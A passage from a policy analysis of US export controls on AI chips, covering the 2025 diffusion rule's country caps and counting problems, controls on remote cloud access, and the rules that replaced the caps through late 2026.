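National validated end users did not have to count chips that had failed or that they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. A company at its 2027 limit could therefore replace 10,000 H100s that had failed. This is reasonable, since the limit applies to the chips a company has. But it also means that a company can make room for more chips under its limit by reporting some as failed, so BIS would need to check those reports.

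The regulation has no similar allowance for chips under the country cap. If 5% of a country's 50,000 H100s failed each year, the country would have about 45,000 left after two years and no clear right to license replacements. BIS's older licence exception for servicing and replacing equipment might have covered some replacements.

BIS would have known much less about the first tier. Sellers had to send BIS a first-tier buyer's certificate only if the buyer received at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Universal validated end users had to report their holdings in both the first and middle tiers, so BIS would have had figures for the largest cloud companies, but no running total for Germany or Japan. This gap was acceptable because the rule did not cap first-tier countries, but to ration chips among them, officials would first have to find out how many each one had.

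### First come, first served

BIS never enforced the caps, so we can only infer how they would have filled up. The rule gave no buyer priority over others in the same country, and BIS was to presume approval until the total reached the cap. Buyers would therefore probably have received chips on a first-come, first-served basis.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company without validated status applies first, for 45,000 H100s. BIS approves the application, which leaves room for 5,000 more under the basic cap. A Malaysian hospital network then applies for 6,000. BIS could license 5,000 of them or refuse the whole order, but it would have no obvious basis for taking chips back from the cloud company. The Malaysian government might think the hospitals are more important, but it has no formal say in the decision.

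The purchase-order requirement makes this worse for some buyers. A company with cash can sign an order in January, while a ministry may have to wait for a budget and then run a public tender, and by then the cap could be full. The public dashboard would probably have added to the rush, because buyers who saw the total approaching the cap would have had reason to order early.

The other channels would have softened the effect on small and large buyers. The hospitals could still have bought 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception, or more if they had separate owners. The cloud company could have become a national validated end user and stopped drawing on the cap. Mid-sized buyers would have been the most likely to lose out, because they needed several thousand chips but could not justify the cost of the guards, audits and personnel checks that validated status required.

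It also matters when the cloud company gains that status, because BIS said the company's new chips would then count toward its own limit instead of the country's. BIS did not clearly explain what would happen to the 45,000 chips already licensed to the company. If BIS moved them to the company's limit, the hospitals could have their 6,000. If it left them in the country's total, Malaysia's cap would stay nearly full even though the company's new chips no longer counted toward it. A government in this position would have done well to get its largest companies validated before they bought any chips.

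BIS could have reduced the rush by releasing the country cap in quarterly steps, as it did with the limits for national validated end users. A late applicant would then have waited at most three months for the next release, though each quarter's share would still have gone to whoever applied first.

### How the count can go wrong

Chips are hardest to count under the small-order exception. Thirty buyers, each using the full allowance, can bring in more TPP in one year than the basic cap permits in three. They may all be genuine, but one owner could also pose as several unrelated buyers and claim an allowance for each. Every seller sees only its own sales and relies on the buyer's signed statement, so only BIS can compare purchases across sellers.

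The signs to look for are groups of new companies with the same address, directors or data centre, and repeated orders just below a reporting threshold. Either can be innocent. Universities, for example, often share a data centre. Customs data would help only partly. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to companies that file US export declarations, exporters had to mark small-order shipments with the code C75 and could not use the small-order exception when selling through distributors. But a chip that goes directly from Taiwan to Malaysia would not normally appear in US export filings.

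Counting chips where customers use them would make it harder to split orders between owners, because the count would not depend on the name on the invoice. BIS's November 2026 rule does this for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the threshold is 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, and data centres that work together as one system count together. Investigators would still have to establish which sites are linked.

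A more ordinary problem is that the published figures could be out of date. BIS said it would update the dashboard regularly, but a copy from September 2025 was still dated 10 February. This hardly mattered by September, because BIS had dropped the rule, but companies preparing to comply between February and May would have been using an old total if they relied on the page. A seller might notice the problem when BIS refused an application for a country that still appeared to have room, or when the published total jumped.

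The inventories can also be out of date. If a chip disappears from a data centre in early August, just after the count due on the 1st, the next routine report that would show it missing is not due until mid-January. Validated end users had to report theft or loss in transit within 30 days, but this works only if someone notices the loss and is willing to report it.

BIS left applicants to calculate TPP themselves, which would lead to some errors. An applicant who used the advertised "sparse" speed, for example, would use up twice as much of the cap as necessary. Officials could easily catch this by comparing the TPP per chip on each application with the known figure for that chip model.

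If chips licensed for Malaysia are diverted to users in China, Malaysia's total is too high and officials underestimate China's computing power. The diverted chips also use up part of Malaysia's cap that honest buyers there could have used. Possible signs of diversion include a data centre that uses much less electricity than its reported chips would need, or a customer that keeps reordering without adding visible capacity. Inspectors may also find that the serial numbers on site do not match the seller's records.

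The half-yearly inventories would not catch most of this, because BIS required them only from validated end users. For ordinary buyers under the country cap, the main record was the licence itself, unless BIS attached reporting conditions to it. A dashboard built on those licences could therefore show the wrong locations for chips even if it listed every BIS approval correctly.

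## Controlling remote access through the cloud

A licence requirement can stop a company from receiving a chip, but the company can still rent time on the same kind of chip from a cloud company. The customer sends data and instructions over the internet to a data centre, where the chips process them and send back the results. Export-control lawyers call this remote access.

Renting can make a country quota leak in both directions. Suppose Polish buyers have used up the basic cap of 50,000 H100s:

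- Inward: Polish companies rent another 30,000 H100s in Germany, which had no cap. They now use 80,000, while BIS's total for Poland still shows 50,000.
- Outward: A data centre in Poland rents 20,000 of its chips to a Chinese company. The total still shows 50,000, but Poland has the use of only 30,000, and the Chinese company has the use of 20,000 that it could not have bought.

Distance does little to limit remote access. A training run takes weeks, so a delay of a tenth of a second in reaching the data centre hardly matters, and most chatbot users would not notice it.

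BIS advised in January 2009 that US export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore still rent one abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* calls this gap simple.

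A government can close the gap by making the chips' owner promise, as a condition of getting them, not to rent them out for certain purposes. Or it can require a licence whenever a certain kind of customer gets the use of enough chips, whatever the owner promised. BIS relied mainly on owners' promises in 2025 and on customer-based licensing in November 2026.

### The 2025 conditions on cloud companies

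In the diffusion rule, BIS left most chip rental unrestricted and focused on the training of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish their weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). BIS added the weights of such models to its list of controlled items if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. About 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would need nearly ten months to do that many. Without some limit on renting, a company that could not buy 10,000 chips could have rented them for most of a year and brought the finished model back to its own country.

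The main safeguard was in the certificate that first-tier buyers had to sign. According to the text in AGORA, the buyer promised not to rent out the chips, without BIS's permission, for training these models for any customer that was located or headquartered outside the first tier, or whose ultimate parent was. A German cloud company would have needed permission to train such a model for a Warsaw start-up or for the Warsaw subsidiary of a French company.

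The certificate did not apply to chips in the United States, because nobody had exported them. For these chips, BIS added to its published list of "red flags", circumstances that should make a company look more closely at a deal. The new red flag applied when a cloud company was about to help train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the first tier. BIS worried that the customer could easily send the model's weights abroad. If that required a licence and the customer did not have one, the cloud company might have helped to break the law. BIS told cloud companies to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to apply.

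A red flag is a weaker control than a promise, so on a plain reading the Warsaw start-up could have trained its model in Virginia if it gave a credible assurance that the weights would stay in the United States. It could then have served Polish users from there. The same training job in Frankfurt would have needed BIS's permission.

The rule still allowed other kinds of renting. A Polish hospital network, for example, could have rented 5,000 H100s in Frankfurt to run an existing model on medical scans or to train a smaller one. None of those chips would have counted toward Poland's cap, because the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to count licensed chips against the country that hosted them. It also wanted the chips' owner to apply for validated end user status, regardless of who would use them. The caps therefore did not limit how much AI a country could use, as long as enough of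 the chips were in other countries.

The training condition would have been hard to enforce. Cloud customers often rent bare machines and run their own software, so the cloud company may not know what they are training. A customer could also have split a large training run among several providers so that none of them saw 10^26 operations. And because the control did not cover models with published weights, a customer could have said it would publish the weights and then kept them private.

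### The November 2026 licence

Under the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered in the barred countries or have an ultimate parent there. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot escape the requirement by not asking. BIS also expects suppliers and data centres to look into who owns their customers. It reviews licence applications case by case.

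The threshold is fairly low:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number that makes 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| One server with eight H100s | 126,000 | 95 |
| One TPUv7 | 36,400 | 330 |
| One Nvidia GB300 chip | 60,000 | 200 |
| One rack of 72 GB300 chips | 4.3 million | 2.8 |

The GB300 figures use Nvidia's dense 4-bit speed, about 15,000 trillion operations a second, which gives the chip its highest score. A data centre could rent at most two full GB300 racks to a Chinese company without a licence. The threshold is less than half of what a single middle-tier buyer could have received each year under the 2025 exception for small orders. Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to do 10^26 operations. A Chinese company below the threshold can still run models or train small ones, but it cannot train a leading model in a useful amount of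 time.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Unconnected sites apparently count separately. If so, a Chinese company could rent 7,000 H100s by taking 700 from each of ten unrelated operators. It could run ten copies of a model on them quite easily, but training a single model across them would be much harder.

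BIS also had to deal with chips that had already left the factory. US export law treats a change in an item's user or use as a "transfer", even if the item doesn't move. A Malaysian data centre may therefore need a licence if it stops serving local customers and rents the same chips to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale.

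This is also why BIS did not have to declare renting itself an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip-research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the licence requirement still depends on supplying the chips or changing their use. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position considerably but not entirely abandoned it.

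This leaves a gap for chips in the United States, because selling an accelerator to a data centre in Texas is not an export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also list forthcoming legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access itself.

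Data centres already providing more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. To rely on this exemption, an operator must know roughly what its customer is running. The 2025 training condition posed the same difficulty.

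By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused related loans. BIS also used the rule to require licences for shipments to five more countries, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the remote-access control.

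### Two disputes about the rule

It is unusually hard to tell who wrote the rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

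But the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, had been working on such a rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a plan that officials might share with industry as early as September. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, since the Treasury and the National Security Council could have rewritten a Commerce draft. Who wrote the rule matters somewhat in practice because it lists BIS officials as the contacts for questions, and they may not have chosen its wording.

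The other dispute is about data centres that served Chinese companies before November. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about their legal status "contestable". The operators have a fairly good defence in BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014. They can also cite BIS's June 2026 guidance, which confirmed the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad but, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, did not require data centres to stop using the chips.

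BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of that requirement. The hardest cases will probably be those in which a local company owned the chips but built the whole data centre for one Chinese tenant. The operator might say it was renting out computing power, while BIS might say the tenant was the real recipient of the chips. If BIS is right, a licence obtained now would not necessarily protect the operator from penalties for what it did earlier.

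### How the two designs differ

| | 2025 conditions | November 2026 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | Companies from outside the first tier, including Poland and India | Companies from the barred countries |
| Uses affected | Training the most advanced closed models | Any use except commercial recommender systems |
| What triggers it | Operations used to train the model | Computing power available to the customer |
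| Chips already delivered | Only if the owner had signed the certificate | Yes, if their use changes or existing services continue |
| Chips in the United States | A warning sign | Not covered |

The rule aimed to keep the most advanced AI in close allies' hands, so the 2025 conditions treated a Polish start-up that wanted to train a leading model much like a Chinese one. The November licence does not restrict Polish customers, who can rent as much computing power as they can pay for.

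The November threshold is also easier to check, because an operator knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer even if it doesn't know what the customer is doing with them. But the 2025 conditions were better targeted, since they didn't affect a company that only wanted to run a chatbot. BIS gave up some of that precision when it covered running models as well as training them. This was perhaps unavoidable, because the same chips can do both and an operator cannot easily tell which one a customer is doing.

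### Renting in place of missing chips

If new supply collapsed and Poland could not get 20,000 H100s it had ordered, its quickest substitute would be chips already running in other countries, because new factories take years to build. Neither design would stop Polish customers from renting those chips for ordinary purposes.

Renting can also get more work out of the existing chips. If Poland would have kept its 20,000 chips busy 40% of the time, a cloud company that keeps its chips busy 80% of the time could do the same work with 10,000. The saving would be smaller if all the customers needed the chips at the same hours, as offices in neighbouring countries tend to.

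Still, renting does not create more chips. The 10,000 chips that Poland needs probably have users already, and Poland would have to outbid them. A country could have a generous legal right to rent and still get very little, just as it can have a high cap and receive no chips. The 2025 conditions might have freed some capacity by stopping companies outside the first tier from renting large blocks for training, but first-tier companies could have taken that capacity for their own training.

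The November licence could free a little more capacity, because barred-country companies would have to give up any capacity above the threshold that BIS did not license. The reported attempts to sell chips suggest that sellers are already looking for new users for some of it. This gain would come only once, and if it came before a shortage, other customers would presumably have taken the capacity by the time the shortage began.

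Some work is also unsuitable for chips rented abroad. A defence ministry may refuse to send secret data to another country, and the law may bar a hospital from sending patient data. Both would lose access to the rented chips if an attack cut the network. Governments could reduce these risks by reserving domestic chips for sensitive work and renting chips for the rest. This is one argument for the domestic capacity that several allies are planning.

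### Who could switch it off

A country that owns chips at home can usually keep using them after a political dispute, at least until they need parts or software. A tenant can lose access in minutes. Take a Polish ministry that rents from an American cloud company in Frankfurt:

- The cloud company could suspend the account, or decline to renew the contract and sell the capacity to a higher bidder.
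- The German government could use emergency powers to claim the data centre's capacity for German users.
- The US government could put pressure on the company directly, or change the export rules that apply to its chips.

The November rule gives some idea of how fast Washington could act. It took effect on the day it was published and gave existing services 90 days. BIS aimed it at the barred countries, but officials could presumably write a similar rule for a longer list of countries. Poland would have reason to worry about this in a shortage, when American customers would want the same chips. It might prefer to rent from a German company, but it would still be partly within US reach, because US export law also applies to the German company's chips.

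American pressure on foreign data centres might be weaker in a shortage, however. BIS's main threat to operators that ignore the November rule is that they will have trouble getting more chips. If hardly any chips are on sale, an operator may decide it has little to lose by keeping its best-paying tenant. BIS could still use fines and the supply of parts as leverage, and the operator would have to consider what happens when production recovers.

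Under the 2025 rules, a company with universal validated end user status had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security 60 days' notice before transferring chips between countries. Giving customers in another country remote access to the chips would be faster, because the chips would not have to move. Controls on shipments alone would therefore do little to keep computing power in the countries to which a rationing plan had allocated it.

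### Counting computing hours

If rented chips count toward a country's ration, officials need to measure how long customers use them as well as their TPP. The November threshold measures only how much computing power a customer can use at once. On a literal reading, a Chinese company needs a licensed supplier to rent 800 H100s for an afternoon, but not to rent 700 all year. The threshold is a reasonable way to prevent large training runs, but it would be a poor measure of how much of a scarce supply someone has used.

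An average over the year would be fairer:

Rented share = TPP rented × hours rented ÷ hours in the year

Suppose Poland's ration is 5,000 H100s and it has 3,000 at home, which leaves 2,000 to rent through the cloud. If officials counted average use over the year, Poland could rent 2,000 for the whole year or 8,000 for three months. If they counted peak use instead, the three-month rental would use up four times as much of the ration, and Polish companies would have no reason to return chips early.

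The hours also have to come off another country's total. Suppose Germany has 10,000 H100s and rents 2,000 of them to Polish customers all year:

| Method | Germany | Poland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by host, as in 2025 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 |
| Count rentals for Poland without deducting them from Germany | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Count by user | 8,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |

Only 13,000 chips exist, so the middle method counts 2,000 of them twice. Counting by user best shows who benefits. Idle chips should probably still count against the host's quota, which would give Germany a reason to make sure someone rents them.

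Cloud companies already record most of the necessary data, because they bill by the hour. BIS's January 2026 rule for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, is a partial model for reporting it. The rule requires the buyer to screen its remote users and the licence applicant to list those from China, Russia and six other places. A rationing authority could ask for a similar list, updated every month or quarter, that covers every partner country and shows the chips and hours each customer used.

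Deciding which country the use belongs to is harder. If a Polish bank rents 1,000 chips, the hours clearly belong to Poland. But many people use AI through a service such as a chatbot, whose American owner runs the chips itself and doesn't rent them to anyone in Poland. If officials ignored this use, Poland could get a lot of AI without drawing on its ration. If they counted it, they would need to know where each question came from, and Polish users might lose access to the chatbot in November because the country had used up its hours. Counting only large rentals of whole chips, and not shared services, would be simpler but would give a less complete total.

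Resellers could hide the user too. A Dutch company might rent 5,000 chips in Germany and sublet them in small lots to customers in several countries, so each reseller would have to report its own customers. Exempting small rentals from reporting would spare small firms the paperwork, but it would also encourage large users to split their rentals. Comparing reported hours with a data centre's electricity use would help inspectors find chips that were busy when the operator had reported them idle, but not identify who was using them.

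Finally, BIS may lack the legal power to collect these figures from everyone. It can attach reporting conditions to new licences, but in a shortage most computing power would come from chips already in place. Sellers shipped many of those to Germany, Japan and other close allies without a licence. Allied governments would probably have to agree on a common way to count the hours and pass their own laws requiring cloud companies to report them.

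## Why the 2025 quotas were withdrawn and what replaced them

BIS issued the diffusion rule in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The US now controls AI chips through licences for particular countries, deals with particular governments and exemptions for American companies.

### From announcement to removal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, ordered officials not to enforce it. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier.

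Both reasons have some merit. Sellers to Poland, for example, would have had to start filing licence applications and collecting purchase orders. But BIS objected to the rule's side effects, and did not say that the caps would have failed at the rule's main purposes, which were to keep chips out of China and to keep the largest data centres in trusted places.

The announcement did not change the regulations, so the caps stayed in them for another 18 months. BIS planned to remove the caps by the end of the fiscal year in September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), but did not do so until 19 November. Until then, the US government could in principle have started enforcing them without writing a new rule, though companies that had relied on the announcement would surely have objected. The doubt over whether Chinese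 companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences lasted until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring.

According to Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, BIS deleted the country tiers and caps, the exception for small orders, validated end user status for data centres, the control on model weights and the worldwide licence requirement. BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier one for certain groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and Cambodia, and added five more countries. BIS kept its legal reach over the chips, but it would have to rewrite most of the accounting rules to bring back the caps.

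### The argument for caps

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was among the rule's most prominent supporters in industry. In a public statement in April 2025, it asked the administration to keep the tiers and tighten parts of the rule. It wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit on orders that needed no licence, because smugglers could combine many small orders. It also wanted to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington.

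Supporters of the caps made two main arguments. The first was that the caps would keep most of the largest clusters in the first tier while leaving room for ordinary business in countries that are not close US allies. Some of those countries are among those with the most electricity and money, so developers could otherwise choose to train models there. A host government could then seize the chips, spy on the people running them or help someone steal a finished model.

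The other argument was that the caps gave the United States leverage. A country that wanted more chips than its basic cap allowed would have to offer assurances, and a company that wanted more would have to meet BIS's security standards. There was some evidence that this could work. G42, an AI company in the UAE, said in late 2023 and early 2024 that it was removing Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement with security commitments that the US and UAE governments supported.

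But the UAE had no country cap at the time. Its buyers needed licences, and that was apparently enough to get G42 to negotiate. A cap would have added the most leverage over countries whose buyers did not already need licences, and in many of those it would have taken years to matter. For example, Poland was using less than a tenth of its allowance, so it had little reason to make concessions for a larger one.

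### The argument against them

Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft criticised the rule in early 2025. Nvidia said it would weaken America's lead by interfering with ordinary sales, and Oracle warned that it would give Chinese suppliers much of the world market. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the government should keep the security standards for data centres but drop the limits on quantity for middle-tier countries. He argued that customers there could not be sure of getting chips as they grew and would turn to China.

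All of these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and Oracle and Microsoft rent them out around the world. Anthropic needs large numbers of chips, and the quotas would have reduced foreign competition for them. Their arguments therefore have to be judged on the evidence, and the critics' main claim can be checked with numbers.

In June 2025 Kessler told a House committee that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He expected most or all of them to go to companies in China. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, scores about 12,500 TPP:

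- All 200,000 chips would have come to about 2.5 billion TPP, or 158,000 H100s. If Huawei had exported every one, they would have filled the basic caps of just over three countries, out of about 150 in the middle tier.
- Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. If it met that target and exported a tenth of them, foreign buyers would get 750 million TPP, slightly less than the basic cap of one country.

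Huawei's known attempts to export AI chips were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her ministry withdrew the statement a day later. Even if all 3,000 had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 2,400 H100s, or 5% of Malaysia's basic cap. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not yet closed a deal. BIS's May 2025 warning about Ascend chips also meant that foreign buyers took a legal risk.

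Chinese suppliers therefore could not have replaced American ones in 2025, and probably not in 2026 either. The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. In early 2025, a government planning a data centre for 2030 knew that its country had a cap until 2027 and that BIS had published no figures for later years. It might reasonably have kept a Chinese supplier in reserve, and any orders it placed would have helped that supplier grow. There is little evidence on how many governments would have done this, because BIS dropped the caps before any country reached one.

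Smith's proposal probably came closest to addressing both sides' concerns. It would have kept the security standards, which mattered most to the rule's supporters, and let customers grow. But it would not have kept the largest clusters in first-tier countries, so it was unacceptable to anyone who thought their location mattered in itself.

### Negotiated quantities in the Gulf

On 15 May 2025, the day companies were due to start complying with the caps, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a planned data-centre campus. At its full 5 gigawatts, the campus could run about 3.5 million H100s, or 70 times the UAE's basic cap, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of cooling and other equipment. G42 was to build the campus, and American companies were to operate much of it.

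The US and the UAE signed an AI cooperation framework the same month. According to a White House summary, the UAE promised to align its security rules with America's and to invest in US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Because this was a press report of a draft, it is weaker evidence than the Commerce Department's later authorisations.

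In November 2025 the department said it would allow G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each company could receive up to about 2.1 billion TPP.

| Date | Arrangement for the UAE | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Basic country cap, to the end of 2027 | 50,000 |
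| May 2025 | Reported preliminary agreement, per year, if all the chips were GB300s | 1.9 million |
| November 2025 | Authorisation for G42 | 133,000 |
| July 2026 | Licence-free access for the government and approved companies | No quantity announced |

The November figure is more than twice the basic cap but not far from what the diffusion rule might have allowed. As a national validated end user, G42 could have held 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 120,000 in early 2026. G42's reported share in the May agreement was much larger. It would have been equivalent to about 380,000 H100s a year, more than a national validated end user could have held in total by 2027.

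In July 2026 BIS went further with a final rule that gave the UAE government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips, in line with the May 2025 framework (BIS, 2026). The rule also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of favoured partners. In its press release, BIS cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, its status as a defence partner and its support for a US military operation. Chip access had become part of a wider bargain, and Miller & Chevalier describe a general shift towards using export controls as a foreign policy tool.

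The list of approved companies shows that Washington wanted them to be American in return for easing controls. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) names eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. The only Emirati companies are G42 and its cloud business, Core42, two of the UAE's leading AI companies. After 270 days they lose their approved status and have to apply for licences again, unless they become US companies. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the deadline as 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice of a change.

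Other buyers in the UAE gained less. Baker McKenzie notes that sellers still needed a licence unless the recipient and every end user were on the approved list. A bank in Dubai that wanted its own AI servers would therefore have needed a licence, although BIS said it would look favourably on applications from UAE companies. It is unclear whether such a bank would still need one, because BIS rewrote the relevant paragraph in November and the UAE is no longer in any of the country groups for which it restored the old requirement.

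Saudi Arabia has no similar list, so Humain depends on the licences it is granted. A negotiated licence can have conditions tailored to one buyer and site, which a country cap cannot. But without a formula, the next country cannot tell how many chips to expect, and a government with less money to invest in the United States has less to offer in exchange for them.

### Export promotion and Pax Silica

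The administration also wanted other countries to buy more American AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it promised to export American hardware, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted by Miller & Chevalier). An executive order the same month set up the American AI Exports Program to carry this out.

Under the order, groups of companies propose packages for particular countries or regions. Each package must include chips and data-centre equipment, data, models, security and applications. If the Commerce Department chooses a package, the companies can seek government loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but they must still obtain any export licences they need. The programme makes it easier to pay for chips but does not reserve any for the buyer, so sellers can fill other orders first.

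Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department brought together in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chipmaking. Its first members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February. Members sign a political declaration that contains no chip quotas or promises of export licences.

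Membership in Pax Silica gave Singapore little protection. Less than a year after it joined, BIS named it as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Pax Silica chose its members largely for what they could contribute to the supply chain, while BIS was looking at where chips were diverted from it, so a trading hub can be a valuable member and still carry a high risk of diversion.

### The draft of March 2026

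BIS had promised a replacement for the diffusion rule, and in March 2026 Reuters and Bloomberg described a draft. It would have required US approval for AI chip exports to nearly all countries, with stricter conditions for larger purchases. Installations of up to about 1,000 chips would have gone through a simple review. Much larger ones would have needed disclosures, site visits or assurances from the host government. At 200,000 chips, the host country might have had to invest in American AI.

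If the chips were GB300s, the lower threshold would equal about 3,800 H100s, just over twice the small-order allowance of 2025. The upper threshold would equal about 760,000 H100s, 15 times the basic country cap. The draft had no running total for each country, so one company's order would not have reduced how much another could order. But it would have brought back licensing for close allies, including Germany and Japan, which the 2025 rule had mostly exempted.

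The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from White House review within about a week of these reports. It had already said that it would not return to the burdens of the diffusion rule, and a worldwide licence requirement would have been hard to reconcile with that. The draft suggests that officials had given up on country caps but still wanted a say over very large data centres.

### Licences for five countries

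BIS's November 2026 rule set a much narrower requirement, covering only shipments to and transfers within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan notes that sales to American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the seller files monthly reports, and Gayed dates the first reporting cycle to 1 December.

The requirement affects companies differently from the 2025 rule, even when they build next door to each other. Take four companies that each want a data centre in Malaysia:

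| Company | 2025 rule | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American | Licence, or universal validated end user status with no more than 7% of its computing power in Malaysia | No licence if the seller reports; no limit |
| German | Same as the American company | Licence; no fixed limit |
| Malaysian | Licence within the country cap, or national validated end user status | Licence; no fixed limit |
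| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence, with refusal presumed | Licence |

The German company's position has changed the most, because it used to get nearly the same terms as an American competitor and no longer does. The approved list for the UAE also favours American companies, so whether a company is American now matters more than whether it comes from an allied country.

Some small buyers are also worse off than they would have been under the caps, even though BIS withdrew the rule as too burdensome. In 2025 a Malaysian university could have received 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS has since deleted the exception that allowed this, so the university may now need a licence for a single server, unless another exception covers it.

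BIS says the five countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Public evidence supports this for Singapore and Malaysia. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that were sent to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. More recently, US officials have been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, some of which may have led to shipments to China.

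The case had become a political problem by the time BIS issued the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. House Democrats asked for records on whether officials had mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule does not name Megaspeed as a reason, but the timing suggests officials were under pressure to show they were acting.

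The evidence for the other countries is harder to assess. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country account of its reasons. BIS also did not show that new licences would work better than stricter enforcement of the old rules. A licence application lets officials ask who the customer is before the chips leave, but it does not show where the chips are a year later.

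Smugglers might exploit the American exemption by setting up a company with an American parent, which could then receive chips without a licence. The rule applies according to a company's ultimate parent, so it should catch a Chinese company that simply buys an American shell, but not one that uses a cooperative American owner as a front. The main safeguard is the monthly reports, which would at least show BIS if a new company was receiving unusually large shipments.

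All this takes staff. BIS was slower to process licence applications in the first year and a half of the second Trump administration, according to Miller & Chevalier. It received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and has asked for $215 million more in 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. Until it has more staff, honest buyers in the five countries could face long waits even if BIS intends to approve their applications.

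### The law in early December 2026

The United States has dropped most of the 2025 system's numerical limits but kept most of its powers. The foreign direct product rule still covers advanced chips worldwide, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five. BIS can limit the quantity or set other conditions on any licence it grants. It can also act without warning, as it did when it issued the November rule without first asking for public comments, relying on a 2018 export control law.

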